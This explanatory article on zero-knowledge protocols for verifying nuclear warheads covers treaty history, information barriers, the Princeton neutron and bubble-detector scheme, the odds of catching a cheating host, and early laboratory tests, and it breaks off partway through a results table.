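# Zero-knowledge protocols for confirming nuclear warheads without revealing their designs

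## Why is it hard to prove a warhead is real without revealing its design?

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that the objects a state presents as nuclear warheads are real. Governments have studied it for decades but have rarely done it. It would be used under a disarmament treaty in which the state that owns the warheads, called the host, brings a closed container to an agreed site, declares that a warhead is inside, and takes the warhead apart. The other party, called the inspector, watches and needs to be convinced that the warhead is real. Since 2012, groups at Princeton, MIT and several national laboratories have proposed and tested zero-knowledge protocols, named after a concept in cryptography. Such a protocol would let the inspector confirm a warhead while learning nothing about its construction.

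A host that wanted to keep its weapons could put a fake in the container, dismantle it in front of the inspector and leave the real warhead in a bunker. To rule that out, the inspector has to measure what is inside, which is possible because nuclear materials give off radiation, and respond to it, in characteristic ways. But a measurement sharp enough to tell a warhead from a good fake also measures the materials, quantities and arrangement that make up the warhead's design. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes this problem with the robust, well-understood detectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already uses at civilian plants. If used on a weapon component in the ordinary way, these detectors would show the inspector classified information.

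A host has reasons to keep its warhead designs secret even from inspectors whose country has warheads of its own. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, a paper from MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, point out that the information could spread. Knowing how much explosive yield a design gets from its mass, or how its makers shrank it, could help a third party build a weapon sooner. A rival who can model a warhead precisely may also weaken its owner's confidence in the deterrent. The law limits disclosure too. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help other states towards the bomb, and Thomas Shea, who headed an IAEA office on the problem from 1996 to 2002, argues that the ban logically extends to what the IAEA may learn (Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*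 (2008)). On that reading, a host could not simply waive secrecy for international inspectors, even if it wanted to.

### What past treaties counted

Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem. Their treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and inspectors counted warheads only indirectly, through the vehicles that carried them (Yan and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*). This made sense while the aim was to limit what each side could fire at the other, because a missile silo is hard to hide and a warhead with nothing to carry it is a much smaller threat.

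START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, left many warheads uncounted. It capped each side at 1,600 missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 strategic warheads, according to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process*, a Brookings Institution history. Its counting rules credited bombers with fewer warheads than they actually carried, and neither START I nor its successor, START II, required anyone to destroy a warhead (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, 1995). A warhead removed from a scrapped missile could be kept in storage. In mid-1993 the United States held some 16,500 warheads, 6,000 of them waiting for disassembly.

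New START, the last treaty in the series, covered only deployed strategic warheads. The United States and Russia reported a combined 2,893 of these in their final data exchange. Kowitt and colleagues note that the treaty neither limited nor counted tactical weapons, stored strategic warheads or retired warheads.

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Moscow had offered to keep the limits in place. Washington replied that it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant (2026), in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should already have begun (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

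A successor treaty could go back to counting missiles. But if it covered stored and tactical warheads, as President Obama proposed in 2012, inspectors would have to examine the warheads themselves. Some tactical weapons are the size of an artillery shell, and a warhead in storage has no silo or submarine to reveal its presence.

Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet attempted to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. The closest case was in 1992, when newly independent Ukraine was sending an estimated 2,800 to 4,200 Soviet tactical weapons to Russia. Ukraine stopped the shipments in March because its president, Leonid Kravchuk, said he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons. On 18 April the Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed an agreement on the procedure for removal and disassembly, according to an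 account in Russia in Global Affairs. Pifer writes that Kyiv gave up its demand for international supervision that spring, and Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantlement.

So one nuclear state did once agree on paper to let another state watch it take warheads apart, but in practice it seems not to have allowed this. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building, said it was the processing facility and let nobody in. This is one retired officer's bitter recollection. But neither Skipalskiy nor Pifer mentions anybody measuring a warhead to see whether it was genuine, so the claim by Kowitt and colleagues holds up if it is about such measurements. It would be too strong if it meant that no state had ever agreed to be watched.

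### Information barriers and agreed attributes

The older answer to the dilemma is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures secret data but shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for yes and a red light for no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent 1996 to 2002 designing one in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The project was meant to let the IAEA permanently monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes, so that the material could not be used in weapons again.

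The parties had to decide early how much to prove. According to Shea, they considered options ranging from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They chose a modest option, in which the IAEA would accept plutonium and uranium in classified forms without trying to establish that the objects were warheads or warhead parts. Confirming that an item was a particular model of warhead would have raised far greater security concerns.

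The parties were left with a short list of attributes, unclassified properties that a genuine item should have. Langner and colleagues, who worked on the equipment, give three. Plutonium had to be present. It had to be weapons-grade, which the parties defined as a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 (two isotopes, or variants, of the element) below 0.1. And its mass had to exceed a threshold, which the parties had still not fixed in 2001 and expected to set separately for each inventory. Mayhew (2021) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that the initiative never got as far as a method for uranium.

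In the measuring system, a shielded enclosure held the item, a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter. Simple computers with no hard drives calculated the isotope ratio and the mass, and kept the classified numbers only in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. A separate watchdog circuit cut the power if anyone opened the system during a classified measurement. The inspector saw a yes or a no for each question. For unclassified test material, the operators could switch to an open mode and see the raw data. The designers separated the security functions from the measuring functions so that the instrument would behave the same way in both modes.

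A row of green lights would have told the inspector that the container held at least a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. It would not have shown that the plutonium was a pit, the core of a warhead, because an ingot of the same metal would also pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) write in a note to *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the initiative did not require or involve any classified items and that the parties could present either pits or ingots. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Shea and with Langner and colleagues, who describe a system built for classified forms. Nobody disputes the second claim, which is the one that matters for a treaty on warheads.

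Glaser and colleagues object more generally that once the two sides have agreed on attribute thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. For example, if the threshold were 10 units and a genuine item contained 15, the host could hold back a third of the material from every item and still pass each inspection. Raising the threshold towards the true value would close the gap, but it would also reveal that value to the inspector. Attributes are also hard to measure because the inspector doesn't know the object's layout, which affects the readings. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) surveys the available techniques with this limitation in mind and finds both capabilities and gaps.

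### Who trusts the box?

The information barrier is a source of doubt, as the attributes are. The host needs certification, the assurance that the equipment cannot leak secrets. The inspector needs equipment authentication, the assurance that the equipment works as agreed and that nobody has rigged it. According to the Physics World article *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, an inspector might rig the box to extract the hidden data, and a host might rig it to show green for a harmless object.

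The need to confirm that a warhead is real conflicts in practice with the need to hide its design. The builders of two American prototypes, demonstrated in 1999 and 2000, left out diagnostic functions because any extra output could leak information. The prototypes then developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but vanished in open mode, where the engineers could have seen the cause, and the engineers lost much time tracking them down. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a further barrier to reassure the inspector that the host was not tampering while reading them, but both sides must check anything that such a fix adds.

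Calibration was difficult for a similar reason. An inspector normally tests an instrument on reference material like what it will measure. But only another classified item would closely resemble a classified one, and the inspector may not examine either. Inspectors therefore had to use unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the real item.

Someone also has to supply the equipment. According to Mayhew, if the IAEA had provided it, the United States and Russia would have examined it by methods they would not disclose. If they rejected it, they might not have explained why or returned it. If they approved it, the IAEA would have had to confirm that nobody had altered it in the meantime. The working group proposed that all three parties design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the debate was unresolved when the initiative ended. Modern electronics make the task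 harder. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to show whether one of them performs an extra function. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2020) describe authenticating and certifying information barriers as "extremely difficult".

None of this ended the initiative. Shea quotes the working group's final report, which found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. By then the Bush and Putin governments had lost interest, and in 2002 the parties declared the study complete. American and Russian laboratories kept developing a prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. No inspector has ever used it under an agreement, and the IAEA would still have to authenticate it for itself.

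### Matching a template

The alternative to checking a list of attributes is to compare each item with a reference item, an object both sides have accepted as a genuine warhead. They measure the reference item and record the result as a template. They then measure each inspected item the same way, and it passes if its result matches the template within agreed tolerances. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which properties define a warhead.

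This is a much stronger test for a treaty that counts warheads. Glaser and colleagues say it can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that no nuclear material is missing from the item. The host in the made-up example above could no longer keep its third, because the inspected item would not match.

The objections to templates concern secrecy and trust. A template is a detailed fingerprint of a weapon that reveals far more than three yes-or-no answers, and it has to be kept from one inspection to the next. The Trilateral Initiative's designers made sure that secret data would disappear when the power went off, but a template must be stored where the host is sure that inspectors can't read it and the inspectors are sure that the host can't change it. Shea lists the difficulty of authenticating templates for the IAEA's use among the reasons the initiative did not adopt them.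 The template also depends on a reference item, and if the host supplied a fake as the reference, every matching fake would pass. Inspectors would therefore need a separate way to confirm that the reference item is real.

### Zero knowledge, with marbles

Before settling for information barriers, the Trilateral Initiative's experts looked for a measurement that they could leave completely open because it could not extract classified information. Shea reports that they found none. In 2012, Glaser and colleagues set out to develop one. They borrowed the idea of zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography, where Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff had published the founding paper on the subject in the 1980s.

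Ordinary proofs tend to reveal more than they need to. For example, the natural way to prove that a large number is not prime is to write down its factors, which reveals them to everyone. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the other party that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The proof is an exchange that involves chance, so the doubting party's confidence is a probability, which it can bring as close to certainty as it likes.

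Whether or not secrecy is required, any inspection method should be complete, meaning that a genuine item passes with high probability, and sound, meaning that a fake fails with high probability whatever the host does to disguise it. A zero-knowledge method must also ensure that, when the host is honest, the inspector learns nothing beyond whether the host's claim is true.

Glaser and colleagues illustrate this with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number, say 37. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets, such as 2,915 into each bucket of one pair and 7,302 into each bucket of another. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. In every pair the two buckets hold the same number, so he can be fairly confident that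 this is also true of the tenth pair, which he has not opened. Each bucket in that pair holds 6,480 marbles. Alice empties one bag into each of these two buckets. Bob counts 6,517 marbles in both and accepts her claim.

The protocol is complete because adding equal bags to equally filled buckets always gives equal totals. For soundness, suppose that Alice is lying and the bags hold 37 and 30 marbles. If both buckets started with 6,480, Bob would count 6,517 and 6,510 and reject the claim. To fool him, she has to rig a pair, with 6,480 marbles in one bucket and 6,487 in the other, and hope that he leaves that pair unopened. If Bob chooses at random, her chance is one in ten. If she rigs a second pair, he is certain to find at least one of them, because he opens nine of the ten pairs.

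A one-in-ten chance that Alice cheats successfully is too high for warheads, but Bob can ask to repeat the whole procedure with fresh buckets. A cheating Alice would succeed one time in 1,000 after three rounds, and one time in a million after six. Repeating the procedure is much more efficient than adding buckets to a single round. One round with thirty pairs uses as many buckets as three rounds with ten, but would let her succeed one time in thirty.

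From the nine opened pairs, Bob learns only random numbers unrelated to the bags. The final count of 6,517 could be 37 marbles added to 6,480, or 12 added to 6,505. Suppose Bob knows that a bag holds at most 100 marbles and that Alice draws her bucket numbers evenly from 1 to 10,000. Then any final count from 101 to 10,000 fits every possible bag equally well, so Bob learns nothing about the bag. Only counts outside that range reveal anything. From a total of 10,030, for example, he could infer that the bag holds at least 30 marbles. Such counts occur in one round in a hundred, or one in 10,000 if Alice draws from 1 to 1,000,000. Glaser and colleagues therefore say that Bob gains "arbitrarily little" information. A counter that rolls over to zero when it is full, like a car's odometer, would remove even these cases.

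Alice must follow two rules to keep the marble counts secret. She must never use the same bucket number twice. If she added a bag of 52 marbles to another bucket of 6,480, Bob would count 6,532, compare it with the earlier 6,517, and know that the new bag holds 15 more than the old one. She must also be telling the truth when she says that two bags hold the same number. When the bags held 37 and 30 and the buckets held equal numbers, Bob's two counts differed by 7, which gave him new information about the bags. This is why the definition includes the condition that the host is honest.

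In a warhead inspection, one bag is the reference item, the other is the inspected item, and the marbles are what a detector counts. Bob learns that the two items match, but not that either is a warhead, so the method is a form of template matching and depends just as heavily on a trustworthy reference item. It removes the need for a secret file, because Alice can safely show Bob every number he sees. To build it, the Princeton group needed detectors that could serve as the buckets, each holding a hidden count before the measurement starts.

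## How does the Princeton neutron protocol work?

Alexander Glaser, an arms-control specialist at Princeton University, developed the protocol with Boaz Barak, a cryptographer then at Microsoft Research, and Robert Goldston, a former director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Barak gave an early talk on the idea, *Zero Knowledge Proofs and Nuclear Disarmament*, in February 2012.

The protocol uses a measurement similar to an X-ray, but with neutrons. A beam passes through the item, and each detector in an array behind it counts the neutrons that reach it. Fewer neutrons get through thick or dense parts, so the counts form an image of the item's interior, which the host cannot let the inspector see. The protocol therefore has to compare images of the reference item and the inspected item without producing either in readable form.

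### Counters that roll over

In the 2012 design of Glaser and colleagues, the host prepares two arrays of counters, one for the reference item and one for the inspected item. Each counter, or pixel, holds a number from 0 to 7. The host sets each pixel to a random value and gives the matching pixel in the other array the same value. Suppose a pixel starts at 5 and the neutrons passing through the reference item advance it by 4. The counter rolls over to 0 after 7, so it shows 1. If the inspected item is the same, the matching pixel also goes from 5 to 1.

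The inspector may look at both readings because the random starting value hides what the item added, just as Alice's bucket numbers hid her marbles. Cryptographers call a secret number used this way a one-time pad. The inspector then compares the arrays pixel by pixel, counting the shorter way round the dial, so readings of 7 and 0 differ by one step.

The counter is deliberately coarse, with only eight possible values. In the paper's example, a detector registers 137,531 neutrons. Random variation in such a count is about its square root, here 371, so differences of that size can arise by chance. The counter therefore advances one step for every 512 neutrons and starts again every 4,096. A count of 137,531 takes it through 33 full cycles and four more steps. A fake could pass at a given pixel if it changed the count there by exactly 4,096, but it would need the same coincidence at every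 other pixel where it differed.

The inspector also has to know that the two arrays started out alike. In an early account on the Bristol Cryptography Blog (2012), the inspector checks nine of ten pairs of detectors, as Bob did with the buckets, and the tenth pair is used for the measurement.

Glaser and colleagues tested the idea with a Monte Carlo computer simulation that followed billions of individual neutrons through a model of a much simplified plutonium component in a storage drum. The comparison could distinguish a matching item from one missing 800 grams of plutonium, one with the same mass of plutonium in oxide form, and one made of lead. They noted that a swap of isotopes would be harder to catch and might need extra detectors to the side of the beam.

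The counters were hypothetical, and a real version would probably have been electronic, which would have revived doubts about whether the box had been rigged. Noise was also a problem, because an inspector who saw enough comparisons could begin to estimate the secret count from it. When two arrays start from the same values, they differ only because of random variation in the neutrons, and the size of that variation depends on how many neutrons the item let through.

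### Fast neutrons and bubbles

In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (June 2013), Glaser, Barak and Goldston dealt with both difficulties by replacing the counters with bubble detectors and changing what the host puts into them. They then published the scheme in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the version that most later work cites.

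The neutrons come from a small generator that fuses deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion releases a neutron of about 14 million electronvolts (14 MeV), several times the energy of a typical neutron from nuclear fission. Neutrons have no electric charge, and at this energy they pass through metal that would stop most other radiation. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, report that 44% are lost in an inch of steel and 27% in an inch of aluminium. At that rate, about two centimetres of steel would let through roughly 3,200 of every 5,000 neutrons, which is enough to form an image while still losing enough to give it contrast.

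A bubble detector is a glass tube of clear gel holding thousands of tiny droplets of a liquid that is already above its boiling point. According to *Bubble Radiation Detection* (Peurrung and Craig, 1999), a report from a US national laboratory, the droplets do not boil by themselves because surface tension collapses any bubble with a radius below roughly 100 nanometres. When a fast neutron hits an atomic nucleus in a droplet, the recoiling nucleus can deposit enough energy within that distance to start a bubble too big to collapse, and the droplet turns to gas. In the detectors that Philippe and colleagues used, a droplet a tenth of a millimetre across grew into a visible bubble about six times as wide.

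Gamma rays, which a warhead also gives off, spread their energy too thinly to start a bubble. The choice of liquid, temperature and pressure also sets a minimum energy below which neutrons have no effect. Neutrons lose energy when they bounce off the item or the walls of the room, so an image made with a 10 MeV threshold comes mainly from neutrons that passed straight through the item.

The bubbles stay where they form, so the tube itself stores the count. If it already contains 1,800 bubbles, further neutrons add more. Applying pressure for about ten minutes turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the detector can be reused.

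The protocol needs no chip or power supply. Sébastien Philippe and other members of the Princeton group explained why they wanted to avoid electronics in a 2014 workshop paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*. A host could alter a chip by changing its dopants, the trace impurities that make transistors work, and at the time nobody could reliably detect such a change. The inspector could pick one circuit out of ten at random and take the other nine apart, but a hidden alteration might do nothing until some condition, such as a certain temperature, triggered it during the inspection. The inspector could not open the circuit used in the inspection afterwards, because it had handled secret data.

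After an honest inspection, a bubble detector contains no secret information, so the inspector can examine it and count the bubbles with their own equipment. The neutron generator still has electronics, but it never handles information about the warhead. Peurrung and Craig concluded in 1999 that droplet detectors were ready for arms control and that keeping electronics away from the weapon would make radiation measurements easier to negotiate. They also warned about the effect of temperature. A typical detector's sensitivity changes by a factor of about four across its working range of about 25°C.

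*Zero Knowledge Warhead Verification* (Goldston et al., 2014) suggests pieces of zirconium as an alternative to bubble detectors. Zirconium becomes slightly radioactive when neutrons above 12.1 MeV strike it, and this radioactivity, which halves every 3.3 days, serves as the stored count. Zirconium can hold far more counts than a tube of gel, and nobody can read a preload from it by eye. But measuring the count takes hours or days, and the neutrons also create a second radioactive isotope, so the host would have to preload the zirconium in a particular way to keep the warhead's design secret.

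### Topping up to an agreed total

*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) uses photographic film to explain the scheme. The host first exposes the film to the inverse image of the warhead, which is dark where the warhead's own image will be light and vice versa. The inspection then adds the real image to the same film. If the two images are complementary, the film comes out an even grey.

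With bubble detectors, the host and inspector carry out the following steps, which come from the 2013 paper with some checks that Philippe and colleagues added in 2016:

1. The two sides agree on Nmax, the number of bubbles a detector would show after the agreed dose of neutrons with nothing in the beam.
2. The host seals the items in containers. With a round container, the inspector cannot tell which way the object inside is facing.
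3. The inspector announces the orientations and detector positions to measure.
4. The host, who knows the design and can rehearse the measurement on real warheads, works out the count to expect at each position. In private, the host preloads each detector with the difference between that count and Nmax.
5. The host brings out the detectors under opaque covers, one set for each item, and the inspector decides which set goes with which item.
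6. The beam irradiates the items. Each side uses its own instrument to check that the dose is right.
7. The two sides uncover the detectors, count the bubbles and compare the totals with Nmax.
8. The inspector picks some of the detectors for a further test, in which the host clears them and exposes them again to show that they work.

If Nmax is 5,000 for a pixel and the host knows that a genuine item lets through enough neutrons to make 3,200 bubbles there, the host preloads 1,800. Measuring a genuine item then brings the total to about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 71, the square root of 5,000. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 3,500 bubbles, the total is about 5,300, which is 300 too many, or a little over four standard deviations. A genuine item would deviate that far in either direction only about twice in 100,000 measurements.

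Smaller discrepancies take more bubbles to detect. The gap between a fake and a genuine item grows in proportion to the bubble count, but the noise grows as the square root of the count, so quadrupling the count doubles the gap relative to the noise. With Nmax at 1,000, the same fake would differ from a genuine item by only 60 bubbles and the noise would be 32, so the gap would be less than two standard deviations.

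If the item is genuine, both sides know the average total in advance. The scatter around that average also has to be uninformative, and this is why the preload itself must be random. Counts of neutrons follow the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at random at a steady average rate. Say the preload averages a bubbles and the item contributes b on average. The chance of getting k bubbles from the preload and s − k from the item is

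(e^−a · a^k / k!) × (e^−b · b^(s−k) / (s − k)!).

Adding this up over every k from 0 to s gives the chance that the total is s. By the binomial theorem the sum is

e^−(a+b) · (a + b)^s / s!

This is again a Poisson distribution, and it depends on a and b only through their sum. The host chose a so that a + b equals Nmax, which was public from the start. An item that contributes 3,200 bubbles and one that contributes 1,000 therefore produce the same distribution of totals. The inspector could have generated equally good data at home by drawing random numbers from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5,000, which is what learning nothing means in cryptography.

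If the host instead put exactly 1,800 bubbles into the detector every time, the totals would still average 5,000, but all the scatter would come from the item, so it would be 57 (the square root of 3,200) rather than 71. An inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could estimate the scatter, square it and recover the item's count of 3,200. The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, exposing the bare detector to 36% of the full dose, which adds the right amount of randomness.

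### Why the inspector chooses

The inspector assigns detectors at random because preloading alone would not stop a host from cheating. A host with a fake that lets through 3,500 neutrons could preload the fake's detector with a count of 1,500, bringing the total to the expected 5,000.

Suppose the host presents the real reference item and one fake, with one set of detectors preset to 1,800 for the real item and the other to 1,500 for the fake. The inspector, who cannot see which is which, assigns the sets by tossing a coin. Half the time, each set goes to the item the host intended, and both totals are 5,000. The other half, the total is 4,700 for the reference item and 5,300 for the fake. Repeating the procedure five times with fresh detectors catches a host who cheats every time with a probability of 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%, if the mismatch is large enough to notice.

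A host might preload both detectors with the average, 1,650. The totals would be 4,850 and 5,150 whichever way the coin landed, each about two standard deviations from the expected total. An error that size at one pixel in one round could be mistaken for chance. Philippe and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that retesting would expose it, since the same small errors would recur.

Unlike the marble game, the protocol uses every detector, and the inspector never reads a preload. Glaser and colleagues add that the inspector might make only a few measurements on the reference item, or even none, because the possibility of a check may be enough to deter the host from cheating.

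In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), specialists mostly from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, considered the inspector's late choice one of the most important parts of the proposal. It gives the inspector a real part in the process while the host keeps control of the equipment, and it would work with other kinds of detector. They were less sure that the whole scheme should be called zero-knowledge.

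A host that tries to cheat and fails also reveals information about its warhead. From a total of 5,300, the inspector learns that the item let through 300 more neutrons than the preload allowed for, and an array of such errors forms a faint picture of the difference between the real warhead and the fake. In the 2015 article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Davinroy quotes Glaser calling this "a certain deterrent to cheat".

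But an honest mistake has the same effect. If someone puts a detector in the wrong place or misaligns an item, the inspector may see something the host never meant to show. As a safeguard, Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggested photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors in private and, if nothing has gone wrong, releases them to the inspector, who uses the photographs to confirm that the host changed nothing in the meantime. The host can also shuffle the detectors before the inspector counts them, so that if two genuine warheads differ slightly because of how they were made, the inspector may notice a difference but not where it is.

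### The chance that a cheat escapes

In their 2016 paper, Philippe and colleagues worked out the odds for any number of items. Let n be the number of items, including the reference item, so the inspector checks n − 1 of them. Let β be the largest chance that a mismatch between an item and its preload goes unnoticed in one round of testing. The host presents s fakes and prepares some number of preloads to match them.

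If the number of matching preloads differs from s, at least one item is bound to meet the wrong preload, and the host escapes with a probability of at most β. It is better for the host to prepare exactly s. Then everything depends on whether the inspector happens to give those s preloads to the s fakes. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s items out of n, all equally likely, and only one of them suits the host. The host therefore escapes either by winning this lottery, or by losing it and having the mismatch go unnoticed:

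chance of escape ≤ 1/C(n, s) + β(1 − 1/C(n, s)).

The host wants C(n, s) to be as small as possible. With ten items there are 252 ways to choose five, but only ten ways to choose one, and also only ten ways to choose nine. The best plan is therefore to present either a single fake or nothing but fakes apart from the reference item. In both cases C(n, s) equals n, and the bound becomes

1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

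For n = 10 and β = 0.1, the chance of escaping detection in one round is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. If the host prepares new detectors and the inspector assigns them again for each round, the rounds are independent. The chance of escaping detection in two rounds is then 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04, and in three rounds it is below 0.01.

The earlier examples are special cases of this formula. With two items and a mismatch that is always detected (β = 0), the formula gives the odds of a coin toss. In their 2015 paper, Philippe and colleagues imagined checking 25 items, one of them fake, against a 26th. The host has one chance in 26 of escaping, so the inspector catches the fake about 96% of the time in a single pass. Large batches help the inspector, but a host who submits only fakes runs the same risk of being caught as a host who submits one, and has much more to gain.

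An honest host can also fail a round. If the parties set the test to wrongly reject genuine items 5% of the time, an honest host will fail at least once in two rounds about one time in ten. The agreement would therefore have to say how many retests follow a failure and when a failure counts as proof of cheating. The test is useful only if a cheating host is less likely to pass than an honest one. With only two items and a 5% false-alarm rate, β must be below 0.9.

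Every term in the formula except β can be counted. Philippe and colleagues had to assume a value of β that holds for every possible fake. They assumed that for any object that differs significantly from the reference item, there is at least one orientation and neutron energy at which the test will probably reveal it. With ten items and a β of 0.9, a fake would have a 0.91 chance of escaping detection in each round, and the inspector would need about fifty rounds to bring its overall chance below 1%. If a fake looked identical at every angle and energy in use, β would be 1 and more rounds would not help. This is a concern with 14 MeV neutrons because they barely distinguish one isotope of uranium or plutonium from another. For that reason, Glaser and Goldston were already simulating a second measurement with much slower neutrons.

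### Simulated fakes

To estimate how visible a fake would be, Glaser and colleagues simulated inspections of the British Test Object, a ball 19 centimetres across that laboratories use to calibrate equipment for imaging nuclear weapons. It contains rings of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel, and no nuclear material. The tungsten, the densest of the five, weighs 7.75 kilograms.

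In the 2013 paper, the fake replaced all the tungsten rings with lead rings of the same size. The simulated array had 367 detectors, with Nmax set to 1,000. For a genuine ball, the totals scattered around 1,000 as a Poisson distribution predicts. For the fake, they shifted upwards, with a long tail of high counts, because lead lets more neutrons through than tungsten.

A few unusual detector totals don't show that an item is fake, since about 17 of the 367 detectors will stray by more than two standard deviations even for a genuine item. The researchers therefore tested all the totals together. One simple test averages the squared differences between the totals and Nmax, which should give about 1,000 for a genuine item. When set to wrongly reject 5% of genuine items, this test missed the lead fake less than 1% of the time with only 60 to 65 detectors, while some other standard tests needed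 up to 150. With a miss rate (β) as low as 0.01, a cheating host presenting ten items would escape detection in a round about 11% of the time, nearly all of it by luck in the inspector's assignment.

The 2014 Nature paper raised Nmax to 5,000 and counted only neutrons above 10 MeV. According to Glaser and Goldston, who presented the results at Los Alamos the following year, the simulations again included a case with lead in place of the tungsten rings. In a subtler case, the researchers simulated removing a tenth of the outer ring from the ball, which took away 543 grams, or 7% of the tungsten. According to Physics World, they found that the technique should reveal tungsten that had been removed or replaced by lead, even at fairly small neutron doses.

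Small substitutions take many more neutrons to detect than large ones. Philippe and his co-authors reported in the 2014 workshop paper that an Nmax of 1,000 could be enough to reveal a wholesale removal or swap. But if the host replaced only 7% of the tungsten with lead, the inspector might need an Nmax of 32,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing. That would require 32 times as many neutrons and probably several detectors used one after another at each position, because a single tube can hold a limited number of bubbles. The 32,000 figure is for the straight-through beam alone, and detectors at the sides would presumably lower it.

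These results come from models that assume a steady neutron source and detectors that work as intended. Glaser and colleagues noted that, in practice, the generator must deliver the same dose to every item, and a detector's sensitivity must not drift between preloading and measurement, which requires controlling the temperature. Bubbles from the preload must also look exactly like those from the inspection, or the inspector could count them separately and work out the secret. Glaser told Physics World in 2014 that he did not yet know whether anyone could tell them apart. The group was building an experiment to find out, and Philippe and colleagues published its results in 2016.

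## What have laboratory tests of zero-knowledge neutron imaging shown?

In the Princeton group's first test of its protocol, Philippe and colleagues built a stand-in warhead from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel and put it under an aluminium hood that represented the container. A generator at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, inside a thick plastic shield with a narrow slot, sent 14 MeV neutrons through the cubes. Seven bubble detectors were in a single row behind the cubes, so the image was one line of seven pixels, compared with 367 in the group's earlier simulations.

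The researchers first acted as the host. They measured the reference pattern ten times, preloaded the detectors to match it and placed them behind the pattern to be inspected. Each run brought a detector to roughly 120 bubbles, and the total over ten runs, Nmax, was 1,191 bubbles.

Researchers tested five patterns. One was identical to the reference item. The other four were fakes, made by swapping the pattern left to right, adding a steel cube, removing a steel cube, or replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one.

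### Correcting the counts

A commercial reader photographed each tube from several angles, and software counted the bubbles. In a photograph one bubble can hide another, so the fuller the tube, the more the software misses. Philippe and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a new bubble shows up only if its image doesn't touch an older one. If S is the largest number the reader could ever see, however full the tube, then

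visible bubbles = S × (1 − e^(−real bubbles / S)).

If S, the constant in the saturation curve, were 500, 120 real bubbles would be counted as 107, and 240 would be counted as 191 rather than 214, which is twice 107. This undercounting matters because the protocol relies on the preload and an item's contribution adding up exactly. The researchers fitted the curve to exposures with no cubes in the beam and used it to recover the real numbers.

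The detectors also differed in sensitivity by about 3.7%. For a count of 1,191 bubbles, that is a difference of 44, more than the 35 or so that chance alone would produce, so an honest host's detectors would have looked suspicious. The researchers measured these differences in ten further exposures without cubes so they could correct for them.

The calibration and the host's measurement of the reference item are also counts, so they add noise. If Nref is the number of bubbles the reference item contributes at a detector, the expected variance for a genuine item is 2Nmax + Nref, with Nmax from the calibration, Nref from the host's measurement, and Nmax from the preload and inspected item together. A detector's count would typically be off by about 54 bubbles, compared with 35 in an ideal experiment. Longer calibration would remove most of the excess. The host also has a reason to measure the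 reference item many times, because the error in that measurement could otherwise leak information once inspectors had seen many genuine items.

### Four fakes, one of them nearly missed

To score each case, the researchers took every detector's difference from Nmax, squared it, divided it by the expected variance and added up the seven results:

T = Σ (N − Nmax)² / (2Nmax + Nref).

For a genuine item each term averages about 1, so T should be near 7. The chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom gives P, the chance that a genuine item would produce a T at least as large as the one measured.

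| Pattern under the hood | T | P |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference item | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Swapped left to right | 453.35 | below 10^−16 |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10^−16 |
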